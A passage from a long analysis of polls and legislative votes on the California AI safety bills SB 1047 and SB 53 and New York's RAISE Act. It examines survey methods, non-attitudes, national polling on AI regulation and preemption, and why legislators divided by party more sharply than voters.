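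Bogus respondents are hard to screen out. When Mercer kept only people whose names and addresses matched a voter file, the share of habitual yes-sayers rose from 7% to 12%. Many honest people had refused to give their details, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched. Binder's procedure started from the voter file instead.

### Past votes and language

The AI Policy Institute weighted its July and September samples so that the proportions of Trump and Biden voters matched the 2020 election result. This prevents a sample with too many Biden voters from inflating the overall figures. It does much less to make the Republican figures accurate, because the Trump voters who join survey panels may think differently about technology from those who don't.

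Pollsters have not settled how to weight surveys by politics. *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026), from the polling newsletter Strength In Numbers, describes a monthly survey weighted to both the 2024 vote and an outside estimate of party identification. The Pew Research Center added past vote to its weights in June 2025. Its *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* reports that the effect was small overall, although some results became slightly more Republican.

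The method also relies on people reporting their vote honestly. In Mercer's 2024 survey, respondents who said yes to almost everything claimed to have voted for Trump by 30 points. In the earlier Pew study, which asked about the 2020 election, such respondents claimed to have voted for Biden by 34 to 51 points, so they seem to pick whoever won. In the summer of 2024 the last winner was Biden, so bogus respondents in AIPI's polls may have mainly claimed to have voted for him. If they also called themselves Democrats, they raised Democratic support more than Republican support and exaggerated the party gap. Nobody has published a test of this on AIPI's data.

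AIPI interviewed people only in English, whereas Binder and PPIC also offered Spanish. This difference probably had little effect on the Republican figures. Support was almost the same among Latino and white respondents in AIPI's July poll (60% and 61%) and in Binder's poll after voters had heard more about the bill (83% and 82%). But AIPI's Latino respondents all spoke English well enough to take the survey, and neither AIPI nor Binder published results by language.

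### Did voters have an opinion to measure?

Pollsters calculate a margin of error on the assumption that each respondent has an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse challenged this assumption in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed their answers between interviews almost as if they were choosing at random. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion and answered only because someone asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

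SB 1047 was a real bill, but few voters can have known what was in it. No pollster appears to have published how many Californians had heard of it. The Chamber's pollster asked only what they had heard about AI in general.

The share of respondents who took no side gives a rough idea of how certain these figures are. In the July poll, 22% were not sure about the bill even after hearing arguments for and against it, and 38% did not know how their legislators should vote. In the academics' September poll, about 28% neither supported nor opposed it. People without a degree were less sure in July. For example, 41% of non-graduates were not sure about the public computing platform, compared with 25% of graduates. Unfamiliarity could explain this difference, though graduates may also be more willing to guess.

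YouGov's national poll shows how a question without a "not sure" option can hide undecided people. When asked whether they supported the bill, 78% said yes, 12% said no and 10% were not sure. The next question, whether Newsom should sign it, offered only two answers, and 80% chose "sign" while 20% chose "reject". If everyone who had taken a side stuck to it, about four in five of the undecided chose "reject".

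Random answers would not have created the lead for support among Republicans in July, either. Suppose a fifth of Republicans had tossed a coin between support and oppose. They would have added 10 points to each side. Without them, support would still have led by 11 points, 34 to 23. Uninformed answers could create a false lead only if more of them went to one side than the other.

Christopher Achen replied to Converse in 1975, arguing from the same interviews that people's underlying views were fairly steady and that vague questions caused much of the instability in their answers. Someone who has never heard of SB 1047 may still have a settled view on whether companies should test dangerous products, or whether the state needs another agency. The July answers fit this reading, since 70% of Republicans supported a shutdown capability and 36% supported the Frontier Model Division. People answering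 at random would have supported both at about the same rate.

But a voter can hold both views at once, and their answer then depends on which one the poll's description brings to mind. A Republican who supported the proposal for safety tests in Binder's poll could have opposed the "regulatory agency" in the Chamber's poll three months later without changing any belief about AI.

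## Do national polls show the same pattern, and has it lasted?

Most Republicans nationwide favour some regulation of AI, even in polls by organisations with no stake in a bill. In polls that universities, news organisations and Gallup ran in 2025 and 2026, about half of Republicans or more took the more cautious position, and the gap between the parties ranged from almost nothing to about 25 points. Republicans are less united about state regulation. More oppose than support a federal ban on state AI laws, but usually by modest margins. Pollsters repeated only a few questions and reported the results by party, but those results suggest the gap narrowed between early 2024 and early 2026.

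### A national poll on a California bill

YouGov appears to be the only pollster that asked voters nationwide about one of the three bills. It surveyed 1,136 registered voters for Economic Security Project Action between 11 and 13 September 2024, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. Without naming SB 1047, YouGov told respondents that California's legislature had passed an AI bill that could have national impacts, then used Binder's one-sided description of it.

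The results were also within a point of Binder's, with 78% in support and 54% strongly in favour. The 80% in the sponsor's headline came from the question on signing, which had no "not sure" option.

Economic Security Project Action announced "broad national bipartisan support" but published no figures by party. Overall, 78% of respondents supported the bill. If Republicans were a third of the sample, at least 34% of them supported it, even if everyone else did. With the same split, if 85% of everyone else supported it, so did about 64% of Republicans. YouGov did not include a warning that companies would leave California, but most respondents lived outside the state, so the warning might not have troubled them much.

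### Do Republicans need an advocate's question?

Polls by organisations outside the dispute test whether Republican support depends on wording that favours regulation. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters whether AI regulation should prioritise protecting the public or promoting innovation. Protecting the public won 80% to 19%, with 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats choosing it. This is an easy choice, though, because a voter can put the public first without wanting any particular law.

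The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) at the University of Maryland asks about specific policies and makes the choice harder by having respondents judge strong arguments for and against each proposal before they make a recommendation. Respondents first read a briefing, and experts on each side check the text beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024) describes this method and reports that majorities found four of the five arguments against testing AI programs convincing, but 81% still favoured the tests.

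The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 2,509 adults nationwide in February 2026 and published the results that July in *Common Ground 2026*. In the survey, 79% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules on it. Similarly, 78% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats favoured making AI programs pass a government test before they take part in decisions such as hiring or lending.

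Those tests concern bias, privacy and security in everyday decisions, not catastrophic risk. In PPC's polling, the item closest to the three state bills was an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs, which 78% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats supported. In the 2024 version, the treaty's aims included ensuring that people could always shut such programs down. SB 1047 would also have required developers to ensure this.

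Among California Republicans with an opinion, 61% supported the Frontier Model Division in AIPI's July 2024 poll, not far below the 68% of Republicans nationwide who had backed a federal agency in PPC's survey that February. Support among all California Republicans was only 36%, because many had no opinion. PPC briefed its respondents, which probably helped undecided people choose. Some Republicans may also prefer a federal regulator to a Californian one.

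PPC also surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts in May and June 2026. Republican support for the agency was between 66% and 85% in each. However, for this series PPC picked topics on which earlier surveys had found agreement between the parties, so the results can't show how often Republicans and Democrats agree about AI in general.

A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, found that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

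Quinnipiac University asked about a similar trade-off in September 2026, after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. Its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, and 9% opposed this. If Republicans were 30% of the sample, more than half of them must have supported it, even if every other respondent did too.

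The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) also found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. The same calculation reveals almost nothing about Republican support in this case, because Democrats and independents could nearly have produced that figure on their own. Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, said that the majority included voters from both parties but that the percentages differed, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*.

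### Why are some gaps so much wider?

Republicans and Democrats disagree more about whether the government has done enough to regulate AI. In early 2026, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said it had done too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). The center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens and grouped independents with the party they leaned towards, if any.

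The University of Georgia interviewed 1,000 likely Georgia voters by phone for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) between 7 and 15 October. It asked whether the US government should do more to regulate AI, as opposed to companies regulating themselves. Among Republicans, 61% said yes, compared with 82% of Democrats. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a similar gap in a national poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

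A 2025 poll falls between the two groups. Its researchers report in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 54% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats supported strict regulation. They add that party made no significant difference once they accounted for ideology, race, education and other characteristics. But ideology overlaps so heavily with party that adjusting for it removes much of the party difference.

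| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | Create a federal AI agency | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if development slows | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Cobb County Courier, 2025 | Regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | 12 |
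| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 (Georgia) | The government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | The government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, October 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

One likely reason is that by 2026 the president was a Republican. Republicans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little were also criticising Donald Trump, but they could tell PPC that they wanted a new agency without doing so. In the Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the policy areas Annenberg asked about, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

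Sampling may explain part of the pattern. For example, PPC used opt-in panels, while the Georgia pollsters polled by phone. But Fox News drew its sample from a national voter file and still found a gap of only 6 points, so the questions probably matter more than the sampling.

National results from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) fit this pattern. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers AIPI's June survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. In each party, 72% supported mandatory safety testing before release. PPC, Fox News and Gallup found higher Republican support on their own questions, so Republican support can be high without an advocate's involvement.

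The institute did present its findings favourably. It headed one chart with the claim that every oversight measure it tested had the support of more than 65% of Republicans. The chart leaves out government-led safety standards, which 61% of Republicans preferred to company-led standards.

### Do Republicans want states to regulate AI?

People who want AI regulated may prefer that Congress do it rather than the states. When Annenberg asked which level of government should take the lead, 52% of adults chose the federal government. In the May Fox News poll, 51% of voters thought the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility, while 39% thought state governments should and 54% thought the technology industry should.

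Voters can want federal leadership without wanting preemption, which is federal action that blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws. Congress considered preemption several times from 2025 onwards, and groups that mostly opposed it paid for polls on the idea.

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Common Sense Media, a children's online safety group that led a coalition of 77 organisations against the ban, commissioned Echelon Insights to poll 1,022 voters. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of voters opposed the ban. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. If Republicans were a third of the sample, about 63% of other voters opposed it, so the party gap was probably more than 10 points.

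Republican answers in the poll also varied with the wording. Echelon asked whether people agreed that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Among Republicans, 78% agreed with that statement, while 50% opposed the ban itself. The 50% is the better measure of Republican opposition, because the other statement includes an argument against the ban.

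That November, some Republicans in Congress wanted to add preemption to the annual defence bill. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposed the plan, found 57% of Americans against it and 19% in favour. Among Trump voters, 43% were opposed, according to the institute's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*. The institute's own summary nevertheless claimed majorities against preemption in every demographic group. Some respondents may have disliked using a defence bill to settle the matter, whatever they thought of state AI laws.

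The progressive campaign group Demand Progress (2025) asked about a bill that would prevent states from passing their own AI laws. Republicans appear to have opposed it by only 47% to 41%, and Democrats by 57% to 30%. This is the closest Republican split in any of these polls, and the question did not mention a budget bill, a defence bill or a ten-year limit.

AIPI's June 2026 poll is more informative because it offered a compromise. Respondents could bar states from regulating AI, let them regulate until Congress passed a federal law, or let them set their own rules indefinitely:

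| Who should regulate AI? | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, until Congress acts | 50% | 54% | 48% | 47% |
| States, under their own rules | 20% | 19% | 22% | 20% |
| Bar states from regulating | 16% | 16% | 11% | 20% |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 19% | 13% |

*Source: AI Policy Institute.*

The institute added the top two rows and concluded that 70% of voters wanted states to keep some authority. A supporter of one national standard could add the first and third rows and conclude that 66% wanted federal law to prevail in the end. Among Republicans, both sums come to 67% because equal shares chose the two more extreme options. The parties barely differed, and with about 339 Republicans in the sample, the 7-point gap on the compromise is within the margin of error.

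The compromise option matters most for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because both states acted when Congress had passed no comparable law. About two-thirds of Republicans nationwide chose an option that would allow such laws for now, but only a fifth wanted to protect them from a later federal law.

No supporter of preemption sponsored any of these four polls or the May 2026 poll in Jay Obernolte's California district. A company that had to comply with many different state laws would probably have asked about the cost of doing so. Without such a poll, it is hard to know how firm Republican opposition is.

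Not all company funding comes from opponents of stricter state laws. Anthropic, an AI developer that has supported stricter regulation than many of its competitors, paid for a July 2026 poll on a Massachusetts bill that would require major developers to create safety frameworks. According to GBH, a public broadcaster, 75% of voters supported the bill and most wanted the state to lead instead of waiting for others. Republicans were less supportive than other voters of the nine regulations the poll described, but GBH does not report by how much.

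### Has the party gap changed since 2024?

Comparing polls with different wording can suggest a trend that doesn't exist. In AIPI's June 2026 report, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported a formal review of AI models before release. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports an AIPI result in which 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats favoured what sounds like the same idea. The article's overall figure of 68% matches a question in the June survey that compared formal review, "like new drugs", with a lighter approach. If both results come from that survey, a change in wording turned a 2-point Republican lead in support into a 12-point Democratic lead.

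The Program for Public Consultation provides the best evidence of a trend, because it asked about several proposals in similar words in 2024 and 2026, and about some of them in 2025. The 2025 results are in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Democrats / Republicans in favour (party gap in points) | February 2024 | July–August 2025 | February 2026 |
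|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before use | 88% / 76% (12) | 81% / 84% (−3) | 82% / 78% (4) |
| Government audits of programs in use | 82% / 74% (8) | 78% / 82% (−4) | 77% / 73% (4) |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 81% / 67% (14) | 76% / 77% (−1) | Not given |
| New federal AI agency | 81% / 68% (13) | Not given | 85% / 79% (6) |
| Treaty on large-scale AI | 84% / 71% (13) | Not given | 82% / 78% (4) |

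*Sources: Kull and colleagues; Program for Public Consultation, 2025; Program for Public Consultation, 2026.*

On the four proposals with figures for both 2024 and 2026, the average gap fell from 11.5 points to 4.5. If each party made up a third of each sample, the margin of error on a change in the gap is 6 or 7 points. Three of the four falls are about that size or slightly larger, so the gap probably narrowed. The apparent rebound after summer 2025 is within the margin of error, which is wider for that comparison because PPC interviewed only 1,202 people in 2025.

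The gap narrowed in different ways on different proposals. Republican support rose by 11 points for a federal agency and by 7 for the treaty, while Democratic support changed much less. Republicans may be more comfortable with a new agency when a Republican president would appoint its head. On tests and audits, the gap shrank because Democratic support fell by 5 or 6 points between 2024 and 2026, while Republican support barely changed.

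Part of that Democratic fall may have occurred because PPC surveyed only registered voters in 2024 but all adults later. In Carnegie's California survey, unregistered adults were much less supportive of protecting AI whistleblowers than registered voters were. If they were also less supportive on PPC's questions, the samples aren't fully comparable. The larger rise in Republican support for an agency is harder to explain this way, since adding less supportive people should have lowered it.

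Other repeated questions track the public as a whole, so they don't show whether the parties moved closer together. The share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI was 69% in April 2025 and 74% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an earlier Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had stayed much the same since 2023.

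Polls on general concern about AI are also hard to interpret. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that the parties were equally concerned by late 2025 but still differed on regulation. A few months later, Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Including people who were somewhat concerned narrows that gap from 21 points to 11.

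PPC's latest national figures date from February 2026, before AI companies disclosed that their agents had carried out cyberattacks. The wide gaps in the October polls could mean that the parties have moved apart since then. But those pollsters asked about the government's role and the speed of development, and the Annenberg survey had already found a 24-point gap on a similar question in early 2026.

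## Were politicians more divided by party than voters?

Politicians were much more divided by party than voters on SB 1047. In the California Assembly, 46 of 62 Democrats but only 2 of 17 Republicans voted for the bill, a gap of 62 percentage points, while polls of voters found gaps of 9 to 27 points. The Assembly split in much the same way on SB 53. But every Republican in the California Senate had voted for an earlier version of SB 53, and the New York Senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously. Some of the most prominent opponents of SB 1047 were Democrats, including the governor who vetoed it.

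### How the parties voted in California

The Senate's first vote on SB 1047 comes from the record of major votes that CalChamber (2024) compiles for its members. The Assembly's vote comes from the *Assembly Daily Journal* (California State Assembly, 2024). For SB 53, CalMatters' copy of the Senate floor analysis lists the senators who voted in May 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the Assembly members who voted yes that September.

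| Floor vote | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate, 21 May 2024 | 32–1 | 30 yes, 0 no, 2 not voting | 2 yes, 1 no, 5 not voting |
| SB 1047, Assembly, 28 August 2024 | 48–16 | 46 yes, 7 no, 9 not voting | 2 yes, 9 no, 6 not voting |
| SB 53, Senate, 28 May 2025 | 37–0 | 27 yes, 0 no, 3 not voting | 10 yes, 0 no, 0 not voting |
| SB 53, Assembly, 12 September 2025 | 59–7 | 55 yes, 5 no or not voting | 4 yes, 16 no or not voting |

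*Sources: CalChamber; California State Assembly; CalMatters; FastDemocracy. The first row counts Marie Alvarado-Gil, who did not vote, as a Democrat, because she joined the Republicans only later.*

Most Republican senators did not vote, so the 32 to 1 vote was less bipartisan than it looks. In California a bill needs a majority of all members of a house, so abstaining hurts it as much as voting no. CalChamber, which opposed SB 1047, counts an abstention as agreement with its position unless the legislator was absent that day. It explains that some legislators share its view of a bill but don't want to vote against a colleague.

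The Republican abstentions on SB 1047 were probably of this kind. CalChamber's record shows that most Republican senators also abstained on a social media bill that CalChamber opposed, but all 40 senators voted for a change to labour law that it supported.

### SB 1047 in the legislature and in the polls

In the week of the Senate's first vote, David Binder Research found a 9-point gap between Democratic and Republican voters. In the Senate, 94% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans voted yes, a gap of 69 points.

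AIPI's two-sided question from July is a fairer comparison than Binder's one-sided one. It can be set beside the Assembly's vote seven weeks later by treating "not sure" and not voting as roughly equivalent:

| SB 1047 | Support, or voted yes | Oppose, or voted no | Not sure, or not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic voters, July | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Democratic Assembly members, August | 74% | 11% | 15% |
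| Republican voters, July | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Republican Assembly members, August | 12% | 53% | 35% |

*Sources: AIPI; California State Assembly.*

Democratic Assembly members supported the bill at almost exactly the same rate as Democratic voters, though the match is partly luck because Democratic voters' support varied from poll to poll. Nearly all of the difference between Assembly members and voters was among Republicans. Even if sampling error had inflated July's figure for Republican support by the full 10 points, Republican voters would still have been almost three times as likely to support the bill as Republican Assembly members were to vote for it.

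Leaving out everyone who took no side gives a similar result. The gap was then 31 points among voters and 69 in the Assembly.

These polls came from supporters of AI regulation, and voters who heard only the opponents' case might have divided more sharply by party. But the effect would have had to be very large for voters to be as divided by party as the Assembly was.

### When did Republican opposition grow?

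According to the California Legislature's history of SB 1047, four committees approved the bill between April and June 2024 with no votes against. The first no vote in committee came on 2 July, when a committee passed it 9 to 1. The next committee vote, on 15 August, was 11 to 3, and the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August.

The Senate then approved the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, so at least eight of the nine opponents had either supported it then or not voted. The Senate had nine Republicans by this time, including Alvarado-Gil, so the vote may have followed party lines, but some of the no votes may have come from Democrats.

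Republican support was therefore already low in May, and over the summer Republicans became more willing to vote openly against the bill. That summer's amendments are unlikely to explain the growing opposition, because they made the bill milder. In August, legislators removed the Frontier Model Division, which Republican voters had liked least.

Republicans' votes differed from one AI bill to another. On the day the Assembly passed SB 1047, 15 of its 17 Republicans voted for SB 942 and none voted against it. That bill requires large providers of generative AI to help people identify content made with AI. But none of the 17 voted for AB 2655, a bill on deceptive AI-generated content about elections, and eight voted against it.

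### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In May 2025, all ten Republican senators voted for SB 53, including Shannon Grove, who had cast the only vote against SB 1047 a year earlier. SB 53 then consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, CalCompute. In the Carnegie California survey that summer, respondents from the two parties differed by more than 14 points on a public computing platform, so senators were less divided than voters, at least on CalCompute.

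A committee approved the new version 9 to 0 a week after Wiener added the transparency duties in July. As with SB 1047, the no votes came near the end of the session, starting with one in committee on 29 August.

Four Republicans voted for SB 53 in the Assembly that September: Diane Dixon, Kate Sanchez, Jeff Gonzalez and Natasha Johnson. Dixon and Sanchez had voted against SB 1047. Three Democrats who had opposed SB 1047, Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia, also voted for SB 53.

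The other 16 Republicans either voted no or did not vote. Only seven Assembly members from either party voted no, so at least nine of the 16 did not vote, more than could have opposed the bill.

The size of the party gap on SB 53 depends on whether one counts those abstentions. Among all members, 92% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans voted yes, a gap of 72 points. This is wider than the gap on SB 1047, mainly because more Democrats voted for SB 53, the milder bill. Among members who voted yes or no, the gap was at most 64 points, slightly narrower than the 69 points on SB 1047. Either way, it was far wider than the party gaps the Carnegie survey reported among voters.

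The Senate approved the final version of SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Only three senators had not voted in May, so at least five of the eight opponents had voted for the earlier version. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the legislature had passed the bill "in a bipartisan vote", but only a fifth of Assembly Republicans voted for it.

The RAISE Act is the clearest exception to the pattern. Beacon's poll in May 2025 found a gap of only 5 points between New York's Democratic and Republican voters. The State Senate passed the bill almost unanimously the following month, which means nearly all the Republicans who voted must have voted for it. That vote was on the stricter June text, so a strict bill on frontier models did not produce a wide party gap in that chamber.

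### Democrats who opposed SB 1047

Seven of the 16 Assembly members who voted against SB 1047 were Democrats, but the bill's best-known Democratic opponents held other offices. On 15 August 2024, before the legislature had passed the bill, eight of California's Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom about it. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Luis Correa, according to a footnote in a later letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* calls their intervention in state politics unusual.

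Lofgren was the most active of the eight. She told Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit" and that he should veto it, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). On 19 August she and Eshoo wrote to the Assembly's Democratic Speaker, Robert Rivas, who still voted for the bill nine days later. After the veto, she said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the issue.

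Nancy Pelosi and London Breed also opposed the bill. In *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, cited Pelosi and the members of Congress in its appeal to the governor.

The bill's supporters objected to members of Congress getting involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter to Pelosi and the eight others. Gandhi called it surprising that they were trying to obstruct a state bill while Congress was "mired in gridlock" on AI.

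These nine were more than a fifth of California's 40 House Democrats at the time. Even if the other 31 all favoured the bill, opposition was about twice as common among the state's House Democrats as among the Democratic voters in AIPI's July poll, 10% of whom opposed it. The comparison is rough, because most of the 31 may have had no firm view of a state bill.

Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 even though two-thirds of Democratic voters in July had wanted him to sign it. More Republican voters had also wanted him to sign it than not, but that lead was within the margin of error. Many Republican legislators had refused to support the bill, which passed without them. Party differences therefore don't fully explain the gap between politicians and voters on this bill.

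### Why a vote and a survey answer are not on the same scale

The Assembly's 62-point party gap and the voters' 27-point gap are not directly comparable, so the 35-point difference doesn't measure how much more divided politicians were. Legislators vote publicly on the whole text of a bill, often after weeks of lobbying, while survey respondents react privately to a few sentences and may never think about the subject again.

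A legislator's vote can also reflect things other than an opinion of the bill. CalMatters' copy of the floor analysis gives the Assembly's vote on SB 53 as 45 to 7, but the official total was 59 to 7. The 14 additional members probably added their yes votes after the bill had received the 41 it needed. Those votes put them on record as supporters without affecting whether the bill passed.

A yes-or-no vote can also exaggerate a small difference of opinion. Suppose legislators rate a bill from 0 to 10 and vote for it if their rating is above 5. If every Democrat rates it 6 and every Republican 4, the parties are only 2 points apart in their ratings but 100 percentage points apart in their votes.

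Now suppose that voters in each party have the same average ratings as their legislators but disagree more among themselves. If their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, about 63% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans support the bill, a gap of 26 points, which is close to the one in AIPI's July poll. A legislature can therefore look far more divided than the public even when each party's politicians and voters hold the same views on average.

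This effect can't fully explain the votes on SB 1047. In July, a majority of Republican voters with an opinion favoured the bill. If Republican legislators had shared the average view of those voters and agreed closely with each other, most would have voted yes.

Uninformed answers also narrow the gap in a poll, because random answers split in much the same way in both parties. But only 10% of Democrats opposed SB 1047 in July, so at most a fifth of them could have been choosing at random between support and oppose. If a fifth of each party had done so, the gap among everyone else would have been about 34 points, still well below the Assembly's.

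### Did people who shape policy differ from voters?

Asking politicians and voters the same question would avoid most of these problems. A survey from August 2025 came close. POLITICO and two research centres at the University of California, Berkeley, the Citrin Center and the Possibility Lab, questioned 1,445 registered voters and a separate group of about 500 "policy influencers", who were subscribers to POLITICO Pro, a news service for people who work on policy.

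The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation's *California Voters Are Straying From Their Dem Leaders, Poll Finds* lists AI, immigration and vehicle emissions among the subjects on which influencers and voters differed sharply. The influencers were subscribers to a policy news service, who may include lobbyists and officials' staff as well as officials, so the poll does not necessarily show the split between Democratic politicians and their own voters that the headline describes.

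The policy influencers wanted more regulation of social media than voters did. POLITICO's article *Poll shows California policy influencers want harsher social media laws than voters* (2025) reports that 75% of them backed fact-checking posts and 67% supported blocking students from using social media at school. By contrast, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which most voters in several polls had supported. People with political influence are evidently not always more reluctant than the public to regulate technology.

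Comparing all influencers with all voters can't show whether influencers were more divided by party. If the influencers included a larger share of Democrats, the overall results could differ even if Democrats in both groups gave the same answers and Republicans in both groups did too. For SB 1047, the relevant comparison is between Republican influencers and Republican voters, because the gap between legislators and voters on that bill was widest among Republicans.

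## Why might politicians divide where voters do not?

Few Republicans in California's legislature voted for SB 1047, although no published poll found more Republican voters against the bill than for it. Many Americans would expect such a gap between politicians and voters. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), large majorities in both parties blamed elected officials, not the public, for polarisation in government. On average, respondents thought that only 35% of federal officials' decisions match what most Americans would decide.

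Political scientists have studied several reasons why politicians might divide where voters do not, and some of their work can be checked against polls and votes on AI. But an explanation for California must also fit New York, where nearly every Republican senator who voted backed the RAISE Act.

### Conservative in principle, liberal in particulars

In a 1967 book based on surveys from 1964, Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril reported that about half of Americans were conservative when asked about general principles, such as whether the government interferes too much. Yet about two-thirds were liberal when asked about specific programmes. *Ideology in America* (2012), by Christopher Ellis and James Stimson, found the same pattern over later decades. It uses the term "conflicted conservatives" for people who call themselves conservative but want the government to do more on most specific matters.

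A politician can't oppose regulation in general and support a particular safety test as comfortably as a voter can. Activists, donors and primary opponents hold Republican candidates to conservative principles, and business groups track how they vote. A Republican legislator may therefore see a safety test as another regulation on business, even when Republican voters think it sensible.

Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) offers an unusually direct test. In November 2025, the group's pollster asked 2,257 likely voters whether they worried more that the government would regulate AI too much or not enough, then asked the same about business:

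| More worried that the government will... | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not regulate AI enough | 68% | 71% | 71% | 62% | 9 |
| Regulate AI too much | 21% | 20% | 20% | 24% | −4 |
| Not regulate business enough | 44% | 65% | 47% | 25% | 40 |
| Regulate business too much | 45% | 27% | 43% | 61% | −34 |

*Source: Demand Progress.*

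The parties were 40 points apart on regulating business but 9 points apart on regulating AI, almost entirely because Republicans answered the two questions differently. Among Republicans, 61% worried about too much regulation of business and 62% about too little regulation of AI, so at least 23% gave both answers.

Some of the difference may come from the questionnaire. Demand Progress campaigns against the technology industry's influence, and its poll began by asking whether people trusted AI companies and whether large technology companies had too much influence. The published results also list "not enough" first for AI and "too much" first for business. If respondents saw the answers in that order, the order could have shifted the results by several points. That might explain all of the 6-point difference among Democrats, but not the 37-point difference among Republicans.

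Neither question in the poll described a particular rule, so the poll doesn't quite compare a principle with a rule. It does show that many Republicans make an exception for AI, though they might do the same for banks or drug companies.

A harder problem for this explanation is that legislators also vote on particular bills. Most of the Assembly Republicans who refused to support SB 1047 voted the same day for a bill on labelling AI-generated content, so a general dislike of regulation didn't determine their votes. The kind of regulation may matter more. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They found broad support in both parties for AI policy, including some of the more controversial types of regulation, though only about 2% of the 7,355 legislators they invited took part.

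The researchers also studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They conclude that agreement on mild measures later turned into disputes over stronger ones. SB 1047 was a strong measure, and its new regulator divided voters more than any other part of the bill. But New York's Republican senators voted for the RAISE Act when it had fines of up to $30 million.

### Had voters learned their party's position?

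The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people learn from politicians and commentators which side people like them are on, rather than working through complicated policies themselves. Politicians learn their party's position first, so they may divide on a new issue before their voters do. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of attitudes to immigration, summarises later research on these elite cues, which tend to work best when an issue is complex or people know little about it.

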